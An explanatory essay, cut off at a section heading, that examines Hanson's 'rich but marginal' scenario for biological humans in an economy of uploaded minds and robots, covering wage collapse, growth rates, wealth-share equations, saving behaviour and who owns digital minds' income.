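# Whether biological humans could keep their share of wealth in an economy of uploaded minds and free robots

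## The claim that biological humans would become rich but marginal

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) considered an economy in which engineers can copy human minds into computers but cannot yet build equally capable minds from scratch. He predicted that the copied minds would multiply very fast, and that wages would fall for them and everyone else while the world's total wealth rose. He advised readers who did not want to be among the heavily copied minds to get used to the idea of leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage", meaning descendants who live well but own a declining share of the world's wealth.

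Hanson developed the scenario over the next two decades, and economists now discuss a similar one in which the newcomers are AI systems and robots. A group can get richer every year and still fall behind another group that gets richer faster, so biological humans could become both rich and marginal. Whether they would depends on a series of assumptions about copying, wages, ownership and law, some of which are much weaker than others.

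### The terms

An *upload* is a computer model of a particular person's brain that behaves as that person would. Hanson later called uploads *ems*, short for "emulations." He compares uploading to porting software. A programmer who knows a program's language can move it to a new kind of computer without understanding how it works. Similarly, engineers could build an upload without a theory of intelligence, using good models of small brain parts, such as synapses and cells, and a scan of how one brain connects them. A *digital mind* is any mind that runs on computers, whether an upload or an AI built from scratch. *Biological humans* are people who live in human bodies and have not uploaded.

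A *free* robot or digital mind is one that nobody owns and that can itself earn money, hold property and make contracts. A robot with an owner, by contrast, is part of that owner's wealth, as a lorry is.

*Wealth* is the market value of what someone owns at a given moment, such as shares, buildings, land, patents and machines. *Income* is what someone receives over a year, either as wages or as a *return* on wealth, which economists express as a percentage of that wealth. A group's *wealth share* is the part of all privately held wealth that the group owns. In his 1994 accounting, Hanson also counts "human capital", the market value of people's ability to work, as wealth, and he expected most wealth to take that form until uploads arrived. By his measure, a collapse in wages destroys most of an ordinary person's wealth.

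### Why copying pushes wages down

Hanson gives the example of an upload who works as a contract lawyer and has no particular wish for more people like herself. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her spouse, her current job and the painting she owns, and the copy would start with nothing. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. The copy could even start in debt for its new brain and body, as long as it could repay the loan and still live above that minimum. It could start work at once because it would need no childhood or law school.

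Suppose, with invented figures, that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and a copy needs $10,000 for hardware, power and cooling and $5,000 to service its loan. Everyone involved gains from making a copy at that wage, so uploads keep making them, and each one lowers the wage a little by adding to the supply of contract lawyers. An upload unwilling to live on less than $60,000 stops making copies when the wage falls that far, but one content with $15,000 continues until the wage reaches $15,000. Hanson concludes that a handful of willing minds is enough to push the wage down this far, provided there are too many of them to collude to keep their pay up. Most of the earlier contract lawyers lose their jobs even though the number of contract lawyers has risen, and a large fraction of those now working are copies of one person.

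Human workers would keep their advantage only temporarily in professions where no upload has trained. If a trade's wage more than covers an upload's living and training costs, a lender can finance copies to learn it. However, early uploads would lack good bodies, so Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers. He also thought a large family of near-identical minds might do badly in creative work.

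Hanson accepts that very few people today would agree to work for bare upkeep, but argues that selection would change the population. The minds that multiply would be the capable ones who value life even when it is hard, and investors would seek them out because they are the most likely to repay. Wages would then fall towards a *subsistence wage*, which just covers the cost of keeping a worker running. Hanson's book on the scenario, *The Age of Em* (2016), estimates that once engineers have scanned about a thousand competing humans and found a thousand useful tweaks to their minds, almost all wages would be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities.

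Total wealth still rises, because nobody would finance a copy expected to produce less than it costs. Cheap labour hurts people who sell labour and benefits people who own the things labour works with. Hanson writes that ordinary people come out ahead only if they hold a broad mix of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads, and a large enough part of upload wages goes to paying off those loans. They could then stop working and get richer and richer. This would not work for people whose only asset was a salary, so he urged readers to diversify early, or to save more if they could not diversify.

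The 1994 essay distinguishes minds mainly by how much they copy themselves, and only secondarily by whether they are biological. Hanson expected evolution to favour lineages that earn the highest long-run financial return on all their investments, including new copies. Uploads who are reluctant to copy themselves would therefore also lose wealth share, as would uploads who copy themselves recklessly for pleasure. Biological humans are the extreme case of lineages that copy too little, because they cannot copy themselves at all.

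### Why the economy would double in weeks

By 2016 Hanson had added growth estimates to the scenario. He estimates that foragers doubled their numbers about every 250,000 years, farmers doubled their economy about every 1,000 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. He expects an em economy to double every month or so.

His main reason is a point about diminishing returns, which he sets out in Angle Journal's *Brain emulation economies* (2015). Factories today can turn out machines very quickly, but nobody can turn out skilled workers quickly, and extra machines are of limited use without people to run them. A footnote to the 1994 essay mentions the standard way of modelling this, with output as roughly a product of powers of labour and other capital:

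Y = K^a × L^(1−a)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and a is a number between 0 and 1. With a at one third, a common textbook value, doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same multiplies output by 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. The next doubling requires twice as many new machines and again raises output by only about 26 per cent. If factories can also make the workers, K and L double together and so does output. The growth rate then depends mostly on how long the whole system of factories takes to duplicate itself.

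Hanson bases his doubling time of a few weeks on how long factories now take to produce their own mass in goods and on past jumps in the growth rate. Farming sped growth up by a factor of about 250 and industry by a factor of about 67. Dividing the current doubling time of fifteen years by those factors gives roughly three to twelve weeks, but an extrapolation from two jumps is weak evidence. The factory figure has a physical basis, though a plant that produces its own mass in weeks still relies on mines, power stations and chip factories that take years to build today. Hanson does not base his estimate on how fast ems think, and he lists the idea that fast minds greatly raise the growth rate as a myth.

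An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, and even growth much slower than that would be unprecedented. In the 1960s the human population grew at about 2 per cent a year, close to its fastest ever, and at that rate it doubles in about 35 years.

In *The Age of Em*, a talk on his book, Hanson says that all biological humans must retire immediately, but that they start out owning all the capital, which doubles every month if the economy does. Collectively, they get very rich very fast. People who own little besides their ability to work, and who have no insurance or sharing arrangement, run out of money and starve. Hanson recommends making such arrangements beforehand but does not predict that the world will.

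This account has a gap, because if human capital doubled exactly as fast as the economy, humans who began with all of it would keep all of it and would not become marginal. Yet in the book's chapter summaries, the human fraction of wealth falls while total human wealth rises fast, so human wealth must grow more slowly than the whole. Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, writes that asset values should double "about as fast" as the economy. The two claims are consistent only if "about as fast" means slightly slower, and that difference must account for the entire decline in the human share.

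The chapter summaries suggest where the rest of the wealth might go. The fraction of world income paid as wages rises in the em economy because there are so many workers, even though each is poor. Most of those wages go to about a thousand "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one original human, and clans become units of finance. A clan with billions of members could save a great deal even if each member saved very little. The *capital share*, the part of total income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, would then fall while the owners' fortunes soared. It is a poor guide to who is getting ahead here because it doesn't show who the owners are.

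### The same argument with ordinary robots

The argument for rapid growth does not depend on uploads. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, defines a robot as any factory-made machine that can substitute wholesale for most of what workers do, and he derives the population explosion, the fall in wages and the fast doubling from that definition alone. More recently, Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes similarly fast growth from AI and robotics. AI systems first direct human workers, then come fully autonomous robot factories, and then nanotechnology. The stock of physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks.

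Without uploads, the question of ownership changes. An AI built from scratch starts out as somebody's product, while an upload remembers being a person with a bank account and would presumably expect to keep having one.

As of October 2026 there are no free robots, and nobody has come close to emulating a human brain. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium, a large neuroscience collaboration, published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons; a human brain has about 86 billion. Besides a wiring diagram, an upload would require models of how each type of cell turns its inputs into outputs. AI built from scratch has advanced much faster. In 2016 Hanson estimated that human-level AI was two to four centuries away, because experienced researchers had told him their subfields had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance in twenty years. That estimate now looks far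 too slow. On The Jim Rutt Show, the entrepreneur Jim Rutt argued to Hanson that there would be little point in making uploads if designed AI came first. Hanson replied that his scenario requires uploads to be the best option in only a substantial fraction of jobs. AI systems legally own nothing. A software agent can make payments and place trades, but the account belongs to a person or a company.

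### The argument in numbered premises

With the details removed, the case for "rich but marginal" runs like this:

1. Digital minds and robots multiply much faster than people do.
2. Human wages stop mattering, because machines do nearly every job for less than a human needs to live on.
3. Biological humans live on their capital.
4. Digital minds come to own wealth themselves.
5. The wealth of digital minds grows faster than the wealth of biological humans.
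6. Digital minds and governments respect human property.

Therefore biological humans are rich, and their share of wealth falls.

The claim that humans become rich and the claim that their share of wealth falls rest on different premises. Humans get rich because the economy grows, they own part of it and nobody takes it from them. Their share falls because somebody else owns wealth that grows faster. If premise 4 fails and digital minds never own anything, humans keep all private wealth however many robots there are, although very few humans could own it. If premise 6 fails and property is not secure, humans may end up with no wealth.

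Of the six, the claim that machines multiply faster than people is the least controversial, though there is dispute about how much faster. In an exchange on Econlib (2016), one reader of the book found monthly doubling perfectly reasonable, since an em needs only hardware, electricity and a site with a network connection. Another scoffed that GDP could triple every day if AIs and ems simply bought poetry from one another in bitcoin. That objection has some merit, because a surge in what machines sell to one another need not mean a surge in anything humans want to buy. But the human share of wealth would still fall over decades if the wealth of digital minds grew only slightly faster than human wealth.

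Economists have objected to the second premise, on wages. Its limiting case is *full automation*, in which machines can produce every good, or a close substitute for it, without human work. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his view that cheap substitutes lower human pay to their own price and that capital then earns all the income. The guide also reports that the economist Tyler Cowen disagrees. He expects smart machines always to complement somebody's work, and he imagines doctors becoming therapists, persuaders and motivational coaches to wealthy patients. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson answers that complementarity is plausible when machines are very unlike people, but that ems are so like people that an em much better at any one job is probably better at most. This answer is strong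 for uploads but applies less to AI systems with an uneven set of skills, or to customers who want a human to serve them. Imas and Trammell (2026) discuss that last case in an interview, *What remains scarce after AGI*. The worry put to them is that baristas and ballerinas spend part of their earnings on machine-made goods while the machines do not want human-made coffee, so money leaves the human economy and little returns.

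The third premise, that humans could live on their capital, holds only if capital can keep producing without human workers. The collapse in wages depends on the same condition, because it makes human workers dispensable. Trammell points out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that if capital is nearly useless without labour, accumulating more of it quickly lowers what each further unit earns. Other capital owners then lose more than the saver gains, wages rise, and the capital share falls. The two premises therefore tend to be true or false together, and neither helps people who own no capital.

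In his 1994 essay, Hanson comes close to assuming premise 4, that digital minds come to own wealth. His uploads borrow, sign contracts and decide for themselves whether to be copied, and he advised against treating them as property. For AI built from scratch, the premise is a contested prediction about law and politics.

The claim depends mainly on premise 5, that the wealth of digital minds would grow faster. Hanson's evolutionary argument supports this premise, since lineages that spend on frills lose out to lineages that reinvest. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) adds a historical parallel. Industrialists began with far less than landowners but rapidly overtook them, because factories earned more than land and scaled far better. If advanced AI creates new kinds of capital, people who hold the old kinds could fall behind in the same way. But landowners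 could buy shares in factories, so the parallel holds only if something stops humans from buying the new assets. Hanson also notes in *Human Legacies* that through most of history investments have returned more than the growth rate of the economy, so a patient saver could have a larger share of influence over the future than over the present. By that reasoning, a human who reinvested nearly everything might keep or even increase her share. The *reinvestment rate*, the fraction of income from wealth that its owner adds to that wealth, therefore matters as much as the return.

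The last premise is that property stays secure, and its failure would harm biological humans more than the failure of any other premise. Hanson defends it by comparing biological humans with today's retirees, whom people don't kill for their savings. Critics doubt that the comparison holds for a whole species living on rents.

### From a smaller share to a lost position

None of the six premises is about power, so concluding that humans would become marginal because their share of wealth falls requires a further assumption, that a group's influence over production, law and culture follows its relative wealth. Relative wealth is clearly what counts when people bid against each other for things like land or advertising, but it formally doesn't count where each citizen has one vote. A person could therefore accept every premise about wealth and still doubt that it would lead to what writers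 on AI call *gradual disempowerment*, in which humans lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture without anyone seizing power.

Hanson himself expects humans to lose standing. In *The Age of Em*, they receive gratitude but not respect, and they are no longer the centre of attention. He thinks one vote per em would work badly in that world and considers votes weighted by speed a feasible replacement. The typical em runs at about a thousand times human speed, so such a rule, if applied to everyone, would presumably give it about a thousand times a human's vote. His retired humans keep most of the Earth's surface, outside a few dense em cities. In *Human Legacies*, he writes that the ems could easily buy this land but do not care enough to do so.

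## How a group's share falls while its wealth rises

In Hanson's scenario, the human share falls only because human wealth keeps growing slightly more slowly than total wealth. Simple accounting shows how long this difference in growth rates takes to matter and what could sustain it.

### The share equation

Let H be the total wealth of biological humans and D the total wealth of digital minds. The human share is s = H / (H + D), and the ratio of the two holdings, H/D, equals s / (1 − s). Suppose human wealth grows at the rate g_h and digital wealth at the rate g_d. The logarithm of H/D then changes at the rate g_h − g_d, and differentiating the logarithm of s / (1 − s) gives

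ds/dt = s(1 − s)(g_h − g_d)

The ratio of two groups' wealth changes at a rate that depends only on the gap between their growth rates, so if the gap is constant, the ratio changes by the same percentage every year. Humans whose wealth grows by 45 per cent a year lose share to digital minds whose wealth grows by 50 per cent, but they would keep their share if nobody's wealth grew.

The factor s(1 − s) makes the decline slow at first. If humans hold 99 per cent of wealth and the gap is five percentage points, their share falls by about 0.05 percentage points in the first year, which statisticians could easily miss. When the two groups hold equal wealth, the human share falls by 1.25 percentage points a year.

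Each group's growth rate is

g = return × reinvestment rate + (saved wages + net transfers) / wealth

Capital gains count as income here. Net transfers are what the group receives from the other group through taxes, benefits and gifts, minus what it pays. A shortfall in any of these terms has the same effect, so humans who reinvest everything but earn 45 per cent while digital minds earn 50 fall behind as fast as humans who earn 50 per cent and spend a tenth of that income.

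### Copies, wages and endowments

The equation does not include population. If an upload with $1 million makes 999 copies of herself and splits the money evenly, a thousand minds own $1,000 each, and digital wealth is still $1 million, leaving aside the cost of the hardware. In 1994, Hanson thought the number of uploads could grow far faster than their total wealth, so that wealth per copy would fall. He did not think this would be bad from the uploads' point of view, since parents today also choose to have children even though they could be richer without them. A copy who borrows to buy her hardware starts with no net wealth, and she pays interest to lenders, some of whom may be human.

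If wealth includes the ability to earn wages, as in Hanson's 1994 accounting, every new digital worker immediately adds to digital wealth. But a mind that spends its whole wage on power and cooling cannot buy a factory. Who ends up owning things depends on how much of their income digital minds save.

Even if digital minds save only a little of their wages, the human share of wealth could fall substantially. Suppose, with invented figures, that capital earns 50 per cent a year, that digital minds' total wages equal the total return on capital, and that they save 5 per cent of those wages. Humans and digital minds both reinvest all their capital income. Human wealth then grows at 50 per cent a year and total wealth at 52.5 per cent, so the human share shrinks by 2.5 per cent of itself each year. Starting from 99 per cent, it falls to 50 per cent in about 27 years. Humans cannot prevent this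 by saving more, because they already save all their income.

Whether digital minds could save even 5 per cent depends on how far competition pushes their wages down. At a subsistence wage they save nothing. Hanson later estimated that uploaded minds' wages would be up to roughly four times their running costs, which would leave them some room to save. If the digital workers have owners, any surplus goes to the owners.

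A growing population can also change a group's share of wealth if newcomers have a claim on other people's wealth. *Superintelligence 17* describes two ways of providing for new minds that Bostrom considers. If every new human, emulation or AI receives resources from a common pool, selection favours whoever reproduces most, and the population probably grows until resources run short. If parents must instead endow their offspring from their own wealth, they bear the cost of reproducing, which can prevent this runaway growth.

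In the share equation, the common pool is a transfer from humans to digital minds. If humans owned 99 per cent of the wealth but made up a thousandth of the population, and a yearly levy of 1 per cent on all wealth were paid out equally per head, humans would pay nearly the whole levy and get back a thousandth of it. They would lose about 1 per cent of their wealth each year, and more copying would increase the loss. A commenter on the guide objected that continually redistributing wealth away from groups that restrict their fertility causes the crowding people hope to avoid. Trammell makes a related argument about human families, that if governments permanently capped the ratio of the highest income to the median, the future could belong to the people with the highest birth rates. Equal payments per head are therefore risky for a group that cannot copy itself, unless the rules limit copying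 or restrict who can claim.

### Spending that keeps pace with wealth

Suppose nobody saves wages or receives transfers, and everyone earns a return of 50 per cent a year, compounded continuously. Wealth then doubles about every 17 months if none of it is spent. Humans start with 99 per cent of all wealth and live entirely on their capital, while digital minds reinvest everything.

If humans always spend 10 per cent of their capital income, their wealth grows at 45 per cent a year. The gap is five points, and a ratio of 99 to 1 shrinks to 1 to 1 after ln(99) / 0.05 years, or about 92 years. (A yearly transfer to humans of just under 5 per cent of digital wealth would close the gap.) If wealth doubles every month, as Hanson expects the em economy to do, the return is about 830 per cent a year, a tenth of it is 83 points, and the holdings are equal after about five and a half years. Either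 way, digital wealth has to double 66 times. Heavier spending shortens the process a great deal:

| Part of capital income that humans spend | Years to equal holdings at a 50% return | Years if wealth doubles monthly | Growth of human wealth by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92 | 5.5 | about 10^18-fold |
| 25% | 37 | 2.2 | about 970,000-fold |
| 50% | 18 | 1.1 | 99-fold |

Humans who spend half their capital income become 99 times richer over the 18 years in which their share of wealth falls from 99 to 50 per cent, a clear example of the "rich but marginal" outcome.

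If humans started with 99 per cent of wealth and spent a tenth of their income, while digital minds reinvested all of theirs, digital wealth would have to grow about 10^20-fold before the human share fell to half. The Sun's entire output is only about 2 × 10^13 times the power humanity now uses. Wealth can grow faster than energy use, but probably not by a factor of millions. As growth ran into physical limits, returns would fall, and the gap between the two groups' growth rates would shrink. If returns fell to zero after digital wealth had grown a millionfold, humans would still own about 96 per cent of everything.

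The result is very different if human spending stays fixed. In the first year, humans who spend 10 per cent of a 50 per cent return spend 5 per cent of their wealth. If they spend that same amount every year, however rich they get, they can fund it by setting aside a tenth of their initial wealth, which yields exactly that amount at 50 per cent a year. The other nine-tenths grows at the full rate. In the long run, humans have 90 per cent of the wealth that full reinvestment would have given them, and their share settles near 98.9 per cent. With monthly doubling, the fund would need only 0.6 per cent of their initial wealth. Faster growth makes a fixed standard of living cheaper, although people who spend a fixed fraction of their income lose their share faster.

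The human share can stay high even if human spending grows. If spending starts at the same level and grows by 40 per cent a year for ever, its present value is 0.05 / (0.50 − 0.40), or half of initial human wealth. Spending then rises about 55-fold every decade, but the human share still settles at 98 per cent. The share goes to zero only if human spending keeps pace with human wealth, or if something else, such as saved digital wages, makes digital wealth grow persistently faster than human wealth.

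It is unclear whether human spending would keep pace with human wealth. In *Future Wealth Inequity*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that people are psychologically inclined to spend more as they get richer. Trammell cites studies finding that the rich save a larger share of their income than the poor do, and he notes that this pattern holds all the way up the income distribution. Both can be true, since a billionaire spends far more dollars than a teacher but a much smaller fraction of her wealth. If that fraction kept falling as wealth multiplied, humans would be closer to the case of fixed spending. But those studies compare people at different levels of wealth in today's economy. Nobody has observed a whole population whose wealth grows a thousandfold in fourteen years, as it would with a return of 50 per cent.

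The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, wrote on Econlib in 2016 that the world economy will never double in a year, let alone a month, whatever happens with AI. He thinks there are too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks, and that Hanson has nothing like the extraordinary evidence needed to claim otherwise. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking which part of the infrastructure no technological advance could double in a year. That is a fair challenge on the physical limits, but it doesn't address political and social bottlenecks, such as planning permission or a government that forbids the factories. Yudkowsky could answer that only one permissive country is needed.

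If Caplan is right, the human share is much safer than Hanson thinks. A return of 50 per cent is close to Caplan's limit. At a return of 5 per cent, the share held by humans who spend a tenth of their capital income would take about 920 years to fall from 99 per cent to half. The share still falls when growth is slow, but few people today would worry about a shift in ownership that takes so long.

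### Why digital minds might save more

So far, it is only an assumption that digital minds reinvest everything. The main argument for it is that patient owners end up with the wealth, whoever they are.

The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey ended a 1928 paper on saving with the conjecture that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, confirmed this for an economy that has reached a steady state. Each household has a rate of impatience, which is the yearly return at which it keeps its wealth constant. It saves if the return is higher and spends down its wealth if the return is lower. As capital accumulates, its return falls until it equals the most patient household's rate of impatience. That return is too low for the other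 households, so they spend down their wealth until the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages.

Becker's result concerns only the end state. *On Ramsey's conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger, 2013) showed that the economy reaches it. In their model, time is continuous and households cannot borrow. The most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time, no matter who owned it at the start. Economists have constructed exceptions in models where time moves in steps, including one in which the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. Mitra and Sorger also assume a fixed number of immortal households with perfect foresight, which poorly describes an economy full of newly copied minds.

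Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, come closer to that case. In their model, new agents keep arriving with no wealth, as uploads might. They find that when capital can substitute for labour, either the most patient agents own all the capital, as Ramsey thought, or less patient agents keep some of it. The arrival of poor newcomers presumably keeps capital scarce relative to workers, which keeps its return high enough to reward moderately patient savers too.

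An economy in which robots build robots differs from Ramsey's in two ways. First, Becker's impatient households live on their wages, which a human whose labour is worth less than her food could not do. Second, the return on capital may stay high however much people accumulate. The economist Hayashi notes that if the interest rate is constant, the standard model splits households into two groups. Those whose impatience exceeds the interest rate see their wealth shrink towards zero, and the rest see it grow without limit. At a return of 50 per cent, nearly everyone with any capital would be in the second group. Less patient owners would then keep getting richer while losing share to more patient ones, as Hanson describes, instead of becoming poor as in Ramsey's model.

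This is close to the general thesis of *Capital in the 22nd Century*, which Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in December 2025. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow through the generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past, because accumulating capital raised wages and lowered returns. Their evidence includes a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which robustly found that, at least in the United States, capital does not easily replace labour. They argue that full automation would remove this check on inequality, which would then grow as Piketty described.

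In the resulting economy, people who persistently save slightly more than others pull ahead without limit, even when everyone takes the same AI investment advice. If everyone instead had the same taxes, returns, saving rates and luck, Trammell and Patel expect that inequality would settle at an extreme but stable level. Wealth ends up with those who start out richest, are most patient, invest for long-run growth and can commit themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. High birth rates don't help a group keep its share, because children no longer bring in wages.

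Their essay is about inequality among humans. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, an interview from June 2026, Patel extends the argument to machines. He says evolution among AIs, or among firms that contain AIs, would favour the ones that grow, which are probably the ones that save most and never have enough of whatever resource they want. Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, replies that people's preferences don't usually work like this. He says people accumulate wealth partly to win admiration, and then buy things or build libraries. But he accepts that Patel is right about anyone who wants to accumulate for its own sake. Patel says a couple of such agents would be enough, because their part of the economy grows faster than the rest, and Imas offers no counterargument.

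Trammell adds that such agents need not be greedy in the ordinary sense. Some want lasting political or religious influence, and rivals for influence have to keep up with each other. A utilitarian might want unlimited wealth to create more happy beings. He says some rich people already have such preferences, and the only reason these preferences haven't taken over the economy is that owners die and their heirs or foundations spend the money.

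Hanson's uploads would be under much stronger selection than today's rich. He argues that evolution is currently too slow to reshape human values, since a few centuries span only about a dozen generations and the world changes faster than that. Stefanski and Trew (2019) attribute the fall in real interest rates over millennia to selection for patience at the human pace, since patience runs in families and patient people tend to have more children. Uploads could go through many more rounds of selection in a few years. A copy also inherits its original's values far more reliably than a child does, and lenders who favour reliable borrowers would speed up the selection for high long-run returns.

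Uploads may also be better at sticking to a savings plan. In the Overcoming Bias post on future wealth, Hanson says human fortunes are short-lived because the spending habits of parents and children are only weakly related. An upload can live for as long as it can pay for its hardware, so one careful saver could manage the same fortune indefinitely. Some uploads would spend their money on copies and others would hoard it. Hanson thinks the richest individual might then own about 4 per cent of the world's wealth, a hundred times the richest person's share when he wrote the post. He presents this as a guess about the shape of the wealth distribution, and it depends on some uploads reinvesting nearly everything for a very long time.

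However, uploads also have a reason to save less than humans. Hanson noticed in 1994 that interest rates seem low to a fast mind. An upload running at a thousand times human speed experiences a calendar year as a thousand years. Even in an economy that doubles every month, its savings earn less than 1 per cent per year of experience, while a biological human's savings grow about 4,000-fold. If both dislike waiting equally, the human has a much stronger reason to save. Hanson concluded that if fast uploads drove interest rates up, slower individuals would be much more tempted to save.

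The first uploads would be copies of ordinary humans and just as impatient, so the human share might well hold up better at first than the uploads' supposed thrift would suggest. The argument that uploads would be more patient than humans depends on selection overcoming this impatience. That might happen quickly if lenders choose who gets copied. But lenders want borrowers who repay, and a mind that repays every loan and then spends the rest of its income would suit them.

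An AI built from scratch need not have human feelings about waiting. Its designers could make it as patient or as spendthrift as they liked, so the outcome would depend on their choices and on which designs lasted.

### How far human savers could keep up

Very high returns benefit human savers as well as digital ones. At 50 per cent a year, compounded continuously, $10,000 left invested for a decade becomes about $1.5 million. In the interview, Trammell makes this point about people in poor countries, whose savings, even if small, could pay for a great deal of consumption if automation made capital very productive.

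Whether high returns also lead humans to save a larger part of their income is harder to say, because two effects pull in opposite directions. A high return makes waiting more rewarding, but it also means the saver will be so rich later that an extra dollar then is worth little to her. In the standard model of saving, a person who lives entirely on capital lets her wealth grow at the rate

g = (r − ρ) / θ

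where r is the return, ρ is her impatience, and θ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value to her as she gets richer. When θ is 1, the two effects cancel, and she spends a fraction ρ of her wealth every year whatever the return. With an impatience of 5 per cent and a return of 50 per cent, she spends a tenth of her income, and it takes the same 92 years for digital minds who spend nothing to catch up. But if wealth doubles monthly, she still spends only 5 per cent of her wealth a year, which is now less than 1 per cent of her income. Catching up still takes 92 years, where a person who always spent a tenth of her income would lose her lead in five and a half.

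With θ at 2, a value economists often use, she spends more than half her income at a 50 per cent return, and digital minds catch up in about 17 years. Trammell describes this pattern when he says that people who are not easily satiated save more. Complete satiation has the opposite effect, because someone with no use for another dollar, now or later, leaves the rest of her money invested by default, as in the fixed-spending case. How humans would behave depends on whether they would always want to buy something more, but existing estimates of θ come from people whose incomes grow by only a few per cent a year.

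Humans also differ in patience, so selection for patience works within the human group too. Suppose families who hold a tenth of human wealth reinvest everything, while all other humans spend a tenth of their income. The others fall behind, but the thrifty families' wealth grows as fast as that of the digital minds, and in the long run humans keep about 91 per cent of all wealth. Even if the thrifty families start with only 1 per cent of human wealth, the human share never falls below about a half. Differences in patience alone can therefore push the human share to zero only if practically no humans save like the most patient digital minds.

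That is less reassuring than it sounds, because those few families would eventually own almost all human wealth. Everyone else would have the same small share whether the richer owners were human or digital, so the difference would matter little to them in practice, although human owners might be easier to tax, vote against or marry into.

Thrifty families would also have to stay thrifty across generations. Trammell thinks that in an automated world, the only remaining limit on a family fortune would be an heir who spends it. Today, the children of a bankrupt heir can work and save their way back, but without wages they would have nothing to start from. He expects rich families to respond by restricting how much their heirs can spend, and trusts already let people leave wealth to descendants who have no right to spend it quickly. A trust could pay human beneficiaries a comfortable fixed income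 and reinvest the rest for as long as the law allowed. Their position would then match that of the humans whose share settles near 98.9 per cent.

Charitable foundations could do something similar, though American law generally requires them to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year. Trammell calls this minimum close to meaningless when returns are many times higher, and adds that foundations can largely get around it. He is right about the size of the fortune, but the minimum can still reduce a foundation's share of wealth. A foundation that earns 50 per cent and spends 5 per cent of its assets grows at 45 per cent, while digital minds who reinvest everything grow at 50 per cent. That gap wipes out a 99 to 1 lead in 92 years, and if it lasts long enough, the foundation can lose nearly all of its share while its fortune keeps growing.

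Governments might also want the rich to save less. To limit inequality among humans, Trammell suggests taxing large inheritances more heavily and perhaps requiring individuals to spend at a minimum rate, so that the wealth of the keenest savers cannot outgrow everyone else's. If such rules applied to humans but not to digital minds, they would make human wealth more equal but reduce humans' share of total wealth. Legislators have overridden the wishes of dead owners before. One to two centuries ago, most Western countries abolished fee tails, a once common arrangement that kept heirs from selling land by forcing estates to pass intact down a family line.

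## Who owns digital minds and what happens when they are freed

Digital minds can save and gain wealth relative to humans only if they keep what they earn. An owned mind has nothing to save because its earnings go to its owner. The human share of wealth therefore depends on who has the legal right to a digital mind's income.

### Who gets the surplus

Suppose, with invented figures, that a digital mind earns wages of 70 a year, and that its power, cooling and repairs cost 10 a year. Its hardware cost 100 to build. Since capital earns 50 per cent a year, renting that hardware costs 50 a year. The mind's full costs are therefore 60 a year, which leaves a surplus of 10.

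If a company owns both the mind and the machine, it collects 60 a year after paying for power and repairs. Of that, 50 is the normal return on the machine, which could have run other software. Only the remaining 10 comes from owning the mind.

A mind that owns itself but borrowed 100 to buy its hardware, like the copied contract lawyer in Hanson's example, has 60 a year for payments. At 50 per cent interest, 50 of the first year's payments goes to interest and 10 reduces the debt. The mind clears the debt in about three and a half years and then keeps the full 60 a year, while the lender earns the same return as on any other investment. If the mind had only 50 a year for payments, it would cover the interest but always owe 100.

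A free mind that rents its hardware pays 50 to the machine's owner and keeps 10. If it saves all 10 at the going return, it can buy a machine after the same three and a half years. A free mind that already owns its hardware keeps all 60 and can invest it.

| Arrangement | Who receives the machine's return of 50 | Who receives the surplus of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone owns the mind and its hardware | The owner | The owner |
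| The mind owns itself but owes a loan | The lender, as interest | The mind, which uses it to repay the loan |
| The mind is free and rents its hardware | The hardware's owner | The mind |
| The mind is free and owns its hardware | The mind | The mind |

In this example, whoever owns the hardware receives five-sixths of the net income, so humans who own it keep that share even if the minds running on it are completely free. If competition pushes the wage down to 60, the surplus disappears, and owning a mind adds nothing to the value of owning the hardware it runs on.

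Hanson gave a formula for the wage in an interview, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* It has three parts:

wage = hardware and running costs + training cost / number of trained copies + premium

The premium is whatever extra pay it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for that type of job. The middle term shrinks as the number of copies grows, because training that costs a million adds only 10 to the cost of each of 100,000 copies. That money repays whoever financed the training, so only the premium is a lasting surplus.

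Hanson says in the same interview that supply and demand set prices but do not determine who owns what, so his wage forecast is compatible with uploads being either slaves or citizens. He adds that slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence, and that higher wages tempted slavers. This fits the colonial Americas, where land was plentiful and workers were scarce, so free labourers could demand much more than subsistence.

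His later estimate that wages would be up to about four times the cost of hardware and utilities weakens this reassurance, because up to three-quarters of the wage would then be surplus and owning minds would be very profitable. The temptation to own them would be greatest at the start, when human workers still set the wages for most jobs and a mind with small running costs could earn a lawyer's salary. Legislators would probably be writing the first laws on digital minds during that period.

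Ownership can also arise through theft. Hanson warned in 1994 that if pirates stole a single copy of an upload, millions of illicit copies might end up working as slaves. He also told io9 that some uploads would let anyone copy them for any task. Nobody could then charge for the mind itself, and competition among the people running the copies would lower prices, so the surplus would go to customers.

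### Collecting through loans and shares

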